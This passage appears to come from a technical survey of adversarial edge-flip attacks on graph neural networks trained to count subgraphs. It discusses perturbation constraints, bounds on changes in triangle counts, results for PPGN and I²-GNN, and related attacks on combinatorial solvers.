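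The number of triangle-preserving flips depends on how many edges the graph has. Suppose each pair of nodes shares an edge with probability $p$, independently of all other pairs. A third node then has edges to both $i$ and $j$ with probability $p^2$. With $n$ nodes there are $n-2$ candidates, so the probability that $i$ and $j$ have no common neighbour is $(1-p^2)^{n-2}$, and the expected number of triangle-preserving flips is

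$$\binom n2(1-p^2)^{n-2}.$$

For 30 nodes, this gives:

| Edge probability $p$ | Expected edges | Share of flips that keep the triangle count | Expected number, out of 435 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 44 | 75% | 328 |
| 0.16 | 70 | 48% | 210 |
| 0.20 | 87 | 32% | 139 |
| 0.30 | 131 | 7% | 31 |
| 0.50 | 218 | 0.03% | 0.1 |

If the three communities have ten nodes each, the graphs of Campi and colleagues average about 70 edges, which corresponds to $p=0.16$. The formula does not account for the communities, but its prediction of 210 is close to the measured 205.

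At half density, an attacker usually can't flip a single edge without changing the triangle count. The lecture notes *Erdős–Rényi random graphs* show that if the edge probability $p$ stays fixed as the graph grows, the expected number of pairs of nodes without a common neighbour approaches zero. So in a large enough graph, almost certainly every single flip changes the number of triangles.

Many real networks are large but sparse, and in these the constraint has the opposite effect. In a random graph with 3,000 nodes and an average degree of four, 99.5% of all pairs have no common neighbour, so requiring an attacker to preserve the triangle count excludes almost none of the possible additions. It may exclude a larger share of deletions, because in many social networks two friends are much more likely than two strangers to have a friend in common, whereas the formula assumes they are equally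 likely to.

An attacker who keeps adding edges also uses up the available flips. Once $i$ and $j$ share an edge, adding an edge between $i$ and any other neighbour of $j$ would create a triangle, even if it would not have done so before.

### How far a budget can move the count

In the unconstrained space, the correct count can change, and it helps to know by how much. Two nodes have at most $n-2$ common neighbours, so one flip creates or destroys at most $n-2$ triangles. Applying this to each flip in turn gives

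$$|T(\tilde G)-T(G)|\le\Delta(n-2),$$

where $T$ is the number of triangles. The bound is exact for one flip in an extreme case: if every other node has edges to both ends of one edge and there are no further edges, deleting that edge destroys all $n-2$ triangles at once.

Researchers in data privacy need the same bound. To publish a triangle count without revealing whether any particular edge exists, they add random noise in proportion to how much one edge could change the count. The survey *Private Graph Data Release* (2021) distinguishes the largest change over all graphs, which is $n-2$, from the largest change in the graph at hand, which is the largest number of common neighbours of any two nodes and is often much smaller.

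The second number also gives a tighter bound for attacks. Let $a$ be the largest number of common neighbours in the original graph. One flip can raise the number of common neighbours of any given pair by at most one, so the flip after $k$ others can change the triangle count by at most $a+k$. Adding this up over $\Delta$ flips gives

$$|T(\tilde G)-T(G)|\le \Delta a+\frac{\Delta(\Delta-1)}2.$$

In the five-node graph, no two nodes have more than one common neighbour, so $a=1$ and two flips can change the triangle count by at most three. Adding edges 14 and 24 reaches that limit, because it turns nodes 1 to 4 into a 4-clique, which has four triangles. The general bound $\Delta(n-2)$ allows a change of up to six.

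For patterns other than triangles, a result from the theory of large graphs gives a similar bound. It uses *homomorphisms*, which assign each node of a pattern $F$ to a node of $G$ so that every edge of $F$ maps to an edge of $G$. The *homomorphism density* $t(F,G)$ is the probability that a random assignment is a homomorphism. Zhao notes in *Graph Limits* that each triangle in $G$ gives six homomorphisms, one for each order of its three nodes. The triangle density is therefore $6T/n^3$.

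The *cut distance* $\delta_\square$ measures how differently two graphs distribute their edges. For two graphs on the same $n$ nodes, we choose any two groups of nodes $X$ and $Y$, count the edges between them in each graph, and take the difference. The largest such difference, divided by $n^2$, is an upper bound on the cut distance, because the definition also allows relabelling the nodes to make the graphs match better.

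The *counting lemma*, as Böker (2021), in *Graph Similarity and Homomorphism Densities*, states it, is

$$|t(F,G)-t(F,\tilde G)|\le e(F)\,\delta_\square(G,\tilde G),$$

where $e(F)$ is the number of edges in the pattern. One flip changes the edge count between two groups by at most two, because if both ends belong to both groups the edge counts once in each direction. So $\Delta$ flips produce a cut distance of at most $2\Delta/n^2$, and the density of $F$ changes by at most $2e(F)\Delta/n^2$. For triangles, this is $6\Delta/n^2$. Multiplying by $n^3/6$ to get back to the number of triangles gives a bound of $\Delta n$, almost the same as the direct one. *Higher-Order Graphon Neural Networks* (2025) extends the lemma to graphs whose nodes carry numerical features, with a second term for the difference between the features.

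In a dense graph, the lemma means that a few flips cannot noticeably change the density of any small pattern. Ten flips in a graph of 1,000 nodes change the triangle density by at most 0.00006. This bound doesn't help if the task is to give the exact count, since the number of triangles could still change by almost 10,000. It is also of little use for sparse graphs. A graph with 1,000 nodes and 1,000 triangles has a triangle density of only 0.000006, so it could lose every triangle and the change would still be within the bound.

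The lemma does not work in reverse, because graphs with nearly the same densities can be many flips apart. Zhao's example is a pair of random graphs on $n$ nodes in which each edge is present with probability one half. They have almost the same density of every small pattern, and their cut distance is close to zero, but turning one into the other takes about $n^2/4$ flips, even with the best relabelling. For 1,000 nodes, that is roughly 250,000 flips, or half of all node pairs. If a rule only required densities to stay approximately the same and did not limit the number of flips, an attacker could replace one of these graphs with the other.

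### Keeping the degrees fixed

An attacker may also have to preserve every node's degree. The basic edit that does this is the *double-edge swap*, which replaces edges $uv$ and $xy$ with $uy$ and $xv$. Each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains one. According to *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026), a valid swap in a simple graph must not connect a node to itself or duplicate an existing edge.

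A swap deletes two edges and adds two, so it uses four flips. No smaller edit keeps all degrees. If we add an edge between $i$ and $j$, each of them has to lose an edge to some other node, and these two deletions require two additions. An attacker with a budget of three flips or fewer therefore can't change the graph while keeping all degrees. *Constrained Markovian dynamics of random graphs* (2009) also describes swaps as the simplest moves that conserve all degrees.

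A larger budget allows many different edits. Nishimura (2017) notes in *Swap connectivity for two graph spaces between simple and pseudo graphs* that earlier work established that repeated swaps can turn any simple graph into any other simple graph with the same degrees. Scientists use such swaps to test whether a network is unusual by comparing it with random graphs in which every node keeps its degree, as Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016) explain in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*. If the real network has many more triangles than the random ones, its degrees alone do not explain the extra triangles.

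That comparison works because swaps can change the number of triangles. They cannot change the number of ordinary 2-paths, which is

$$P=\sum_i\frac{d_i(d_i-1)}2,$$

or the number of ordinary stars of any size, because those also depend only on the degrees. In the five-node graph, replacing 13 and 45 with 14 and 35 keeps all the degrees and all six ordinary 2-paths by number. But the triangle disappears, and the number of induced 2-paths rises from three to six.

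The two separate triangles and the 6-cycle from the discussion of message passing are also one swap apart. If the triangles are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, replacing edges 12 and 45 with 15 and 24 joins them into a 6-cycle. The correct triangle count drops from two to zero, but if all nodes start with the same vector, a message-passing network gives the same output as before. These four edge flips therefore guarantee over-robustness in any such network that counted the two triangles correctly.

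### Which counts determine which others

Fixing the triangle count as well as the degrees has a larger effect than it may seem, because the counts of three-node patterns are related. Let $m$ be the number of edges and $N_k$ the number of sets of three nodes with exactly $k$ edges among them. Every set of three nodes has zero, one, two or three edges, so

$$N_0+N_1+N_2+N_3=\binom n3.$$

Every edge belongs to $n-2$ sets of three nodes, so counting the edges in all the sets gives

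$$N_1+2N_2+3N_3=m(n-2).$$

Schein notes that with these two equations, any three of the five numbers $m$, $N_0$, $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ determine the other two.

The degrees give $m$ and the number of ordinary 2-paths, $P$. Every triangle contains three ordinary 2-paths, so the number of induced ones is $N_2=P-3T$, and $N_3=T$. The equations then give $N_1$ and $N_0$. *Simplicial Closure and higher-order link prediction* (2018) counts three-node patterns by similar subtractions. For the five-node graph, $m=5$, $P=6$ and $T=1$, so $N_2=3$, $N_1=15-6-3=6$ and $N_0=10-6-3-1=0$. An attacker who must keep all degrees and the number of triangles therefore cannot change any three-node count, induced or ordinary.

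Fixing fewer of these numbers leaves the others room to vary, at least in large graphs. Schein proved that if a combination of up to three of the corresponding densities lies safely inside the range that large graphs can approach, then a graph matching it exactly exists for every sufficiently large number of nodes, provided the counts are whole numbers and satisfy the two equations. So one can fix the number of edges and 2-paths and still choose among many triangle counts. However, the theorem shows only that such graphs exist, and an attacker with a small budget may be unable to reach any of them.

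Counts of four-node patterns can change even when all the three-node counts stay fixed. Nishimura gives an example with eight nodes, four of degree 3 and four of degree 2. An exhaustive search found 6,057 graphs with these degrees:

| Triangles | Number of graphs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,052 |
| 1 | 2,664 |
| 2 | 1,152 |
| 3 | 168 |
| 4 | 21 |

Of the 21 graphs with four triangles, three consist of a 4-clique and a separate 4-cycle, and the other 18 consist of two separate 4-cycles, each with one chord.

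| Number of | 4-clique and 4-cycle | Two 4-cycles with a chord |
|---|---|---|
| edges | 10 | 10 |
| triangles | 4 | 4 |
| induced 2-paths | 4 | 4 |
| 4-cliques | 1 | 0 |
| 4-cycles, induced copies | 1 | 0 |
| 4-cycles, ordinary copies | 4 | 2 |

The last two rows differ because, as *Path Sampling* (2014) describes, the ordinary count of a four-node pattern is a weighted sum of induced counts. For 4-cycles, it is the number of induced 4-cycles, plus the number of 4-cycles with a chord, plus three times the number of 4-cliques. Adding a chord to a 4-cycle moves a copy from one term to another, so the edit may satisfy the constraint on ordinary counts but violate the one on induced counts.

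Nishimura's two shapes share at most two of their ten edges, so turning one into the other takes at least 16 flips, eight to delete edges and eight to add them. No sequence of small swaps can do this if every intermediate graph must also have the right degrees and four triangles, because no other graphs meet those conditions. With a budget of 16 flips, both shapes are in the same perturbation space, but a search that makes only small changes and stays inside the space at every step would explore only the shape it started from.

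Preserving the counts of more patterns leaves even fewer possible edits. Böker cites Lovász's 1967 theorem that two graphs with equally many homomorphisms from every pattern are the same up to relabelling. An attacker who had to preserve all these counts could therefore only relabel the nodes. Different graphs can still have matching counts for all patterns without cycles, known as *trees*. Their tree counts match exactly when colour refinement cannot distinguish them. Colour refinement is a standard test that repeatedly labels each node according to its neighbours' labels. Message-passing networks cannot distinguish any graphs that this test cannot, so without distinguishing node features they cannot detect an edit that preserves all tree counts, even if it changes the number of triangles.

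## Attacks on models trained to count subgraphs

A message-passing network cannot count triangles, so attacking one would only confirm a known limit. In a workshop paper, Campi and colleagues instead attacked PPGN and I²-GNN, two more powerful designs that can count certain patterns in theory, to test whether trained models really count them. A model that had learned how to count triangles would still count them correctly after a few edges were added or removed.

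### What the two models can count in theory

Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*, introduced PPGN. The model stores a vector for every pair of nodes, in a table that at first contains the adjacency matrix. Each layer, or block, updates the table in three steps:

1. Two small neural networks transform the vector of every pair, which gives two new tables.
2. The block multiplies the two tables as matrices, separately for each position in the vectors.
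3. A third network transforms the old vectors, and the block puts the result next to the product.

The multiplication brings in third nodes. If both tables are simply the adjacency matrix $A$, the product's entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ is the number of their common neighbours. The next block can keep this number for pairs that share an edge and replace it with zero for all other pairs. Adding up the whole table then gives

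$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(A^2)_{ij}=6T,$$

where $T$ is the number of triangles, because a triangle has three edges and each edge appears twice in the table. Dividing by six gives the exact count. PPGN can therefore count triangles if training finds suitable parameters.

Maron and colleagues proved that PPGN is at least as good at distinguishing graphs as 3-WL, a stronger relative of colour refinement that labels groups of nodes instead of single nodes. *On the Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Test for Graph Motif Parameters* (Lanzinger and Barceló, 2023) shows which subgraph counts such tests can determine. For induced copies, this depends only on the number of nodes in the pattern, and 3-WL (2-WL in their numbering) can count patterns with three nodes but not four. PPGN would therefore not violate any theoretical guarantee if it miscounted induced 4-cycles.

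However, the limit concerns the hardest pairs of graphs, and PPGN can still be accurate on ordinary ones. On the test graphs of Campi and colleagues, its count of 4-cliques was off by 0.038 on average, compared with 0.81 for the message-passing network GIN. But when Huang and colleagues tested models on counting the 4-cliques at each node in other synthetic graphs, PPGN did no better than a basic message-passing network.

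The two marked nodes let I²-GNN count 4-cliques as well as triangles. After one round of messages, every other node's representation can encode whether the node has edges to both marked nodes. After two rounds, it can also encode how many of the node's neighbours have edges to both. If the node itself has edges to both, each such neighbour completes a 4-clique with it and the marked nodes. Huang and colleagues proved that I²-GNN can count every connected pattern with three or four nodes, which covers all the patterns in the attack.

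### What counts as a successful attack

After every edge flip, the attack recomputes the correct count $\mathcal{C}(\tilde G)$ and measures the model's error against it:

$$\ell_{adv}(\tilde G)=|f(\tilde G)-\mathcal{C}(\tilde G)|.$$

A large error alone does not make an edited graph an adversarial example. Campi and colleagues set three conditions:

- The model's output for the original graph, rounded to the nearest whole number, is correct.
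- The rounded output for the edited graph is wrong.
- The error has grown by more than a factor of $1+\delta$. They use $\delta=1$, so the error must more than double.

For example, suppose a graph has 20 triangles and the model outputs 20.1. An edit reduces the number of triangles to 17, and the output drops to 18.2. The output now rounds to 18 instead of 17, and the error has risen from 0.1 to 1.2, so the attack succeeds. If the output had started at 20.4 and ended at 17.7, it would also round to the wrong number, but the error would only have risen from 0.4 to 0.7. The third condition excludes such cases, where the model was nearly wrong to begin with.

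If the rounded output is wrong, the error is at least 0.5, so the third condition matters only if the original error was 0.25 or more. It rarely matters for triangles, where both models had average errors below 0.02. Under these conditions, an output that is off by one triangle is also as much a success for the attacker as one that is off by fifteen.

### How the attack searches

The attack builds its edits one flip at a time. *Greedy search* keeps only the most damaging flip at each step, while *beam search* keeps the ten best graphs, so a flip that looks mediocre at first can still lead to a strong attack. To save time, the attack can try only a random sample of flips, favoring edges between high-degree nodes.

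After each trial flip, Campi and colleagues recount only the part of the graph near the flipped edge. Their counting algorithm starts from each edge, adds a third node and then a fourth, and checks which pattern the four nodes form. It finds each copy of a pattern several times, for example eight times for an induced 4-cycle and twelve for a 4-clique, so it divides the pattern's total by that number.

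Campi and colleagues used the 30-node community graphs described earlier, with 30% of the 5,000 graphs for training, 20% for validation and 50% for testing. They trained each model five times from different random starting values, or *seeds*, and attacked each trained model on 100 test graphs whose subgraphs it had counted correctly. The budgets were 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the average number of edges, which is about 70, so they allowed roughly 1, 4, 7 and 18 flips.

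### Results

The table gives each model's average error on unedited test graphs, followed by a score for the attack in each perturbation space. The score is the area under the curve of success rate against budget, as a share of the largest possible area. A score of 1 would mean every attack succeeded even with the smallest budget.

| Model and pattern | Error before the attack | Any edits | Count-preserving | Subgraph-preserving |
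|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN, triangle | 0.014 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| PPGN, 4-cycle | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PPGN, 4-cycle with a chord | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| I²-GNN, triangle | 0.007 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| I²-GNN, 4-cycle | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| I²-GNN, 4-cycle with a chord | 0.058 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The constraints make little difference to PPGN on the four-node patterns, where nearly all attacks succeed anyway. They matter much more for I²-GNN, whose score for the 4-cycle with a chord falls by almost half. For triangles, no attack on I²-GNN succeeds once it has to preserve the count.

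The most informative failures are those of I²-GNN on four-node patterns under subgraph-preserving edits. I²-GNN can count these patterns in theory, and the edits keep every existing copy and create no new ones, so the correct count stays the same. The model's output still changes enough to be wrong. PPGN's failures on triangles provide similar evidence, but there are far fewer of them.

Campi and colleagues conclude that training does not find the most powerful version of these models. The attacks do show that the trained models do not compute the exact count, although suitable parameters are known to exist, at least for triangles. But the formal definition of being able to count only requires a model to distinguish graphs with different counts, and a wrong number does not prove that it fails to do this. A model that always returned twice the number of triangles would be wrong on every graph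 with triangles, but would still give different outputs for different counts.

### Do the same graphs fool other models?

Campi and colleagues also tested whether the graphs that fooled one trained model fooled models of the same design trained from other seeds, and many did. With any edits allowed, the transfer score for 4-cycles was 0.87 for PPGN and 0.63 for I²-GNN. Failures shared by several training runs probably come from the design or the training data rather than from unlucky starting values.

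Fewer of the constrained attacks transferred. For subgraph-preserving edits, the 4-cycle scores were 0.58 and 0.23, and I²-GNN's score for the 4-cycle with a chord was only 0.08. Different copies of I²-GNN therefore seem to share weaknesses that involve a changed count more than weaknesses that don't.

The paper gives PPGN a transfer score of 0.50 on triangles under subgraph-preserving edits, which is probably a misprint for 0.050. The original attack scored only 0.09, and the transfer score under count-preserving edits is 0.050. These two transfer scores should match because, for triangles, the two searches had exactly the same options at every step.

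### Why constrained attacks succeed less often

The attack compares the model's output with the count in the edited graph in all three spaces, so the successes that disappear when I²-GNN's triangle score falls from 0.20 to zero were real errors. In many other attack studies, a drop in success under label-preserving edits could mean that some of the earlier successes were correct predictions.

One likely reason for the drop is that edits that change the count can produce counts that were rare in training. Campi and colleagues looked at the edited graphs that fooled all five copies of a model when the attack had a budget of 10% and no constraint on the count. Very high and very low counts were more common among these graphs than among the originals, and for most patterns the average had also shifted. For I²-GNN on triangles, the shift in the average was statistically significant ($p\approx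 2\times10^{-24}$). This is consistent with the model counting triangles well in the range it saw in training and poorly outside it.

The constraints also leave the attacker fewer flips to choose from, only about a fifth of them for 4-cycles. This alone would make attacks succeed less often, even if the model were equally weak everywhere. The published scores do not show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar counts and how much from the smaller choice of flips. One could separate the two by limiting the unconstrained attack to a random sample of as many flips as the constrained attack can choose from.

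Campi and colleagues also used different search methods, with greedy search for the unconstrained space and beam search for the other two. This probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, since every graph that beam search finds in a constrained space also belongs to the unconstrained one. A more thorough search of the unconstrained space would likely find more failures.

With a budget of 25%, the count-preserving graphs that fooled all five copies tended to have more edges than the originals, and Campi and colleagues note that they seem to come from a different distribution. For PPGN on triangles, however, the average number of edges did not differ significantly ($p=0.51$), so a change in density is a less likely explanation for those failures.

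### Edits that the search cannot find

The count-preserving attack requires the count to stay the same after every flip, so it never moves a triangle, a limitation that the five-node graph illustrated. For triangles, it searches only the subgraph-preserving space, so the two columns of the table agree.

By a rough calculation, the search misses about one in seven of the two-flip edits that preserve the number of triangles in a random graph with 30 nodes and 70 independently placed edges. In about 22,000 of these edits, each flip preserves the count on its own. In another 3,700 or so, one flip destroys as many triangles as the other creates, and the search can't reach this second group. The share it misses grows with more flips, because there are more ways to combine such pairs.

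I²-GNN's score of zero is therefore a narrower result than the label "count-preserving" suggests. The attack failed to fool the model with changes that kept every triangle in place, but it did not include changes that move a triangle while keeping the count the same.

A search that allowed temporary changes to the count would be easy to build. It could let the count change along the way and keep only final graphs with the original count, or it could treat a deletion and an addition whose effects on the count cancel out as one step. The second method would have to sample pairs of flips, because there are far more pairs than single flips.

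The search also misses most of the allowed edits when the budget is large. With a budget of one flip, the program can try every edit, so the result is conclusive for the graphs tested. With 18 flips, a 30-node graph has more than $10^{31}$ possible edits, and beam search tries a tiny fraction of them.

### Attack success and ordinary errors

The attack scores closely track the models' errors before the attack. Both models have very small errors on triangles, and the attack succeeds least there. The highest scores occur in cases with average errors of 0.23 or more.

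This is to be expected, because a search over hundreds of graphs will often find a failure even when failures are rare. Suppose a model rounds to the wrong count on 2% of ordinary graphs. If it failed at the same rate on the 435 graphs that are one edge flip away from a given graph, it would miscount about nine of them, and the attack needs only one. The real number varies from graph to graph, because graphs that differ by a single edge are not independent.

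The score of 0.95 for PPGN on 4-cycles suggests that this happens. If the score is calculated by joining the success rates at the four budgets with straight lines, a single flip must have worked on at least a third of the graphs, even if every attack with a larger budget succeeded. One flip hardly changes the density of a graph with 70 edges, so unfamiliar density cannot explain these failures. They may be ordinary errors that the search found.

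The choice of test graphs adds to the effect. Campi and colleagues attack only graphs that a model has counted correctly. This is reasonable, because otherwise the model's existing errors would be counted as successful attacks. But for 3-stars, PPGN's average error was 0.81 and I²-GNN's was 0.60, so many of their rounded counts must have been wrong before any attack. When such a model happens to count a graph correctly, almost any edit can easily make it miscount. For the 3-path, the errors were so large (2.7 and 1.5) that Campi and colleagues could hardly find correctly counted graphs and left the pattern out of the attack.

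The paper does not report comparing the attack with random flips. If ten random flips fooled a model nearly as often as ten chosen ones, the attack would mainly be measuring the model's general inaccuracy. It would still show that the models do not count exactly, because one wrong answer is enough to prove that.

### A test on denser graphs

Campi and colleagues also tested the models without any attack, on graphs much denser than the training graphs. All graphs in this experiment had ten nodes. Each pair of nodes shared an edge with probability 0.3 in the training graphs, which gives about 3 triangles on average, and with probability 0.8 in the dense graphs, which gives about 61.

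| Average error | Sparse graphs | Dense graphs | Dense, output layers retrained | Dense, whole model trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN, triangle | 0.006 | 2.98 | 0.059 | 0.009 |
| PPGN, 4-cycle | 0.059 | 5.40 | 0.29 | 0.040 |
| PPGN, 4-cycle with a chord | 0.10 | 20.0 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| I²-GNN, triangle | 0.003 | 3.25 | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| I²-GNN, 4-cycle | 0.035 | 2.16 | 0.19 | 0.028 |
| I²-GNN, 4-cycle with a chord | 0.020 | 6.75 | 1.56 | 0.30 |

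On triangles, the errors grow by a factor of several hundred or more. Campi and colleagues take this to mean that the models have overfitted to the training graphs and have not learned to detect the patterns. That conclusion seems too strong for triangles, because an error of 3 on a count of about 61 is roughly 5%, and a model that had only learned which counts are common in the training graphs would have been off by more than 50. Both models seem to have learned something close to the right rule, which becomes less accurate as the graphs get denser. The conclusion fits PPGN's results for 4-cycles better, because its average error there is about half the average count of around 10.

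Both models turn a graph into a vector, then use a small network, the output layers, to turn the vector into a count. The errors might come only from the output layers, which could fail on unfamiliar vectors even if those vectors contain everything needed to count. To test this, Campi and colleagues retrained only the output layers, on dense graphs. The errors, shown in the fourth column, fell sharply but stayed five to nine times as high as those of models trained entirely on dense graphs.

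They conclude that the vectors themselves do not separate graphs as well as the theory allows. The results are also compatible with a milder explanation, that the vectors do separate graphs with different counts but the counts are hard for a small network to compute from them. For triangles and 4-cycles, the remaining errors average less than 0.3, so rounding would often give the right count.

### Learning to count or fitting the training data

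Most papers on new counting models don't run such tests. *Using Random Noise Equivariantly to Boost Graph Neural Networks Universally* (2025) follows earlier work in treating a model as able to count a pattern if its test loss is below 0.01. *On The Expressive Power of GNN Derivatives* (2025) highlights errors below 0.001, on the grounds that rounding then gives exact counts. Its training and test graphs come from the same set of 5,000 synthetic graphs.

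A threshold of this kind is based on average accuracy on graphs that resemble the training data. PPGN's error averages 0.014 triangles, about 0.07% of the true count, yet Campi and colleagues found edits that made the model miscount triangles. The *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers have done less theoretical work on graphs that differ from the training data than on graphs that resemble it, so theory offers little help with unfamiliar graphs.

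In *BEACON*, Najafi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested learned counters on real graphs. Their benchmark draws on a collection of more than 26,000 graphs from biology, chemistry, social networks and other fields, with exact counts for patterns of up to five nodes. They trained several models, including PPGN and I²-GNN, on a dataset from earlier research and applied them to the new graphs without further training. They wanted to know whether the models had learned to count or only learned the distribution of counts in the training set. They describe the accuracy as "not very promising", and it varied a lot between patterns.

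They then trained the models briefly on graphs similar to the test graphs. For one of the 29 patterns, they report the *Q-error*, the factor by which an estimate is too high or too low (1 is perfect). On 1,200 sparse graphs with up to 500 nodes and no node of degree above 100, the average Q-error was 1.02 for PPGN, 5.01 for I²-GNN and 8.33 for a plain message-passing network. Without the limit on degrees, PPGN's average rose to 4.01, and I²-GNN ran out of memory. PPGN did better than I²-GNN here, although the attacks on four-node patterns had succeeded more often against PPGN. A model's rank on one kind of unfamiliar graph is evidently a poor predictor of its rank on another.

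Najafi and colleagues point out that retraining a model for new graphs requires correct counts for at least some of them, and anyone who can compute those counts may not need the model. A learned counter is most useful if it works on new graphs without retraining, and these models did poorly at that.

Changing what the model predicts may make the task easier. Vieira, Silva and Ribeiro (2025), in *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation*, argue that models which predict raw counts can generalise badly to larger graphs, because the possible counts vary so much with graph size. They train models to predict how far a count lies above or below its average in random graphs with the same degrees, rescaled to between −1 and 1 so that the target has the same range for graphs of every size. This does not remove the basic limit of message passing, and message-passing networks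 still struggled to predict the scores precisely.

Ordinary message-passing networks also appear to count better in practice than the theory suggests. Pellizzoni, Schulz and Borgwardt (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks Can (Often) Count Substructures*, trained a simple one on seven collections of molecules and got small errors for most of the patterns they tried. The impossibility proof of Chen and colleagues relies on pairs of graphs that message passing cannot tell apart, and such pairs are very rare among real molecules. Four rounds of colour refinement, using atom types, separated the 429,802 different molecules in one collection into 429,730 groups.

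However, Pellizzoni and colleagues point out that a large enough network that can tell all the graphs in a collection apart could memorise their counts, which would not help with new graphs. They therefore look for a stronger condition, which is that a node's vector after a few rounds of messages determines the exact structure of its immediate surroundings. A network can then learn how many copies of a small pattern each kind of surroundings contains, and add them up for graphs of any size. In their molecule collections, this condition holds for more than 97% of nodes if the network runs two more rounds than the radius of the surroundings.

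The condition applies to a particular collection of graphs, and an attacker can produce a graph outside it. For example, without hydrogen atoms, cyclohexane is a 6-cycle and two separate cyclopropane molecules are a pair of triangles, which message passing cannot distinguish from the 6-cycle. A collection of single molecules would not contain that pair as one graph, but an attacker can produce it from cyclohexane with four edge flips.

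## Other tasks whose answer can be recomputed after an edit

Researchers have attacked models on other tasks where an exact rule gives the correct answer for every edited graph. Some recompute the answer after each edit, some use only edits whose effect on the answer they can prove, and some ensure only that the edits cannot make the best possible solution worse.

### Keeping the number of separate pieces

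In 2018, Dai and colleagues formally required attacks to leave the correct answer alone. Their *equivalence indicator* $\mathcal{I}(G,\tilde G)$ equals 1 if two graphs are equivalent for the task and 0 if not, and the attacker may only produce graphs for which it is 1. It has two versions. If an exact classifier $f^*$ is available, then

$$\mathcal{I}(G,\tilde G)=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad f^*(G)=f^*(\tilde G).$$

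If not, the indicator is 1 when the attacker has made fewer than $m$ edge flips, all between nodes that were at most $b$ steps apart.

The second version is a substitute for the first, and the two can disagree. Deleting the only edge between two parts of a graph is a small edit, but it changes the number of connected components. Adding an edge between two distant nodes in the same component breaks the distance rule but leaves that number unchanged.

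Dai and colleagues used the exact version to attack structure2vec, a message-passing network, which they had trained to predict whether a graph has one, two or three connected components. They generated 15,000 random graphs, 5,000 per class, and used 1,500 of them as the main test set. They tested four attacks. The simplest flipped edges at random. The second used the model's gradients to estimate which flips would do the most damage. The third, a genetic algorithm, repeatedly combined and altered the most damaging edited graphs. The fourth used reinforcement learning to train a separate network to choose the flips.

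The table shows the accuracy of the model with five rounds of messages. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Attack | 15–20 nodes | 40–50 nodes | 90–100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| random flips | 97.7% | 85.7% | 82.8% |
| gradient | 97.7% | 75.5% | 68.1% |
| reinforcement learning | 91.3% | 49.5% | 64.7% |
| genetic algorithm | 85.9% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

Every edited graph has as many pieces as its original, so all the additional errors are real. The comparison with random flips, which the subgraph-counting attacks lacked, shows that the choice of edges matters. On graphs with 40 to 50 nodes, random flips lowered the model's accuracy by 12 percentage points, while the genetic algorithm lowered it by 55.

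The reinforcement-learning attacker also worked on 150 new graphs without querying the model about them. On those with 40 to 50 nodes, it lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 44.7%, while random flips lowered it to 87.3%. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model makes consistent mistakes.

The model probably never learned an exact rule, since message passing alone cannot distinguish two separate triangles (two pieces) from a 6-cycle (one piece). Its high accuracy before the attack must then depend on properties that correlate with the number of pieces in these random graphs, such as the number of edges.

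### Edits whose effect can be proved

A program can count the pieces of a graph quickly, but some answers take far longer to compute. Two examples are *satisfiability*, deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and the *travelling-salesman problem*, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. No known method solves every large case of either problem quickly, so an attack that tries thousands of edits cannot solve each edited problem from scratch.

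In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) use *sound* perturbations, which are edits whose effect on the correct answer is known without solving the problem again.

For satisfiability, the formula is a list of clauses, and each clause must contain at least one true term. We can draw the formula as a graph with a node for each clause and each term, and an edge wherever a clause contains a term. Deleting a term from a clause then deletes an edge. Take the formula

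$$(x\lor y)\ \land\ (\lnot x\lor y)\ \land\ (\lnot y\lor z),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Setting all three variables to true satisfies it. An edit that keeps it satisfiable goes as follows:

1. Before the attack, store one satisfying choice of values, here all true.
2. Delete $x$ from the first clause, which leaves only $y$.
3. Check that each clause still has a true term under the stored values. The first two have $y$ and the third has $z$, so the edited formula is satisfiable.

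Deleting $y$ from the second clause would fail this check, because $\lnot x$ is false under the stored values. But the formula would still be satisfiable with $x$ false and $y$ and $z$ true. The check is therefore safe, but it excludes some edits that keep the answer.

If a formula is unsatisfiable, the attacker can add any new clauses, or delete any terms as long as every clause keeps at least one. The edited formula is still unsatisfiable, because any values that satisfied it would also satisfy the original.

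In the travelling-salesman problem, the edit adds a city and changes the answer in a known way. Let $w(A,B)$ be the distance between cities $A$ and $B$. Visiting a new city $Z$ between them lengthens the trip by

$$\delta(A,B)=w(A,Z)+w(Z,B)-w(A,B).$$

Suppose the shortest trip through the old cities has length $L$ and goes directly from $P$ to $Q$. If every other pair of cities has a detour longer than $\delta(P,Q)$, the new shortest trip is the old one with $Z$ inserted between $P$ and $Q$. In any trip that includes $Z$, some cities $A$ and $B$ come just before and after it. Removing $Z$ leaves a trip through the old cities, whose length is at least $L$. The full trip therefore has length at least $L+\delta(A,B) \ge L+\delta(P,Q)$, and inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ in the old shortest trip gives exactly $L+\delta(P,Q)$.

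For example, the shortest round trip through four cities at the corners of a square with sides of 10 has length 40. Suppose a fifth city is added 1 unit below the midpoint of the bottom side. Visiting it between the two bottom corners adds a detour of about 0.2, while the next shortest detour, between diagonally opposite corners, is about 3.0. The new shortest round trip therefore has length of about 40.2.

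Because adding a city changes the correct answer, this edit can also reveal over-robustness, which the edits to formulas cannot.

Geisler and colleagues found that the neural solvers they tested did not generalise well to small edits like these. They argue that standard evaluations are too optimistic, because most datasets cover only an easier part of the problem and probably contain misleading clues to the answer.

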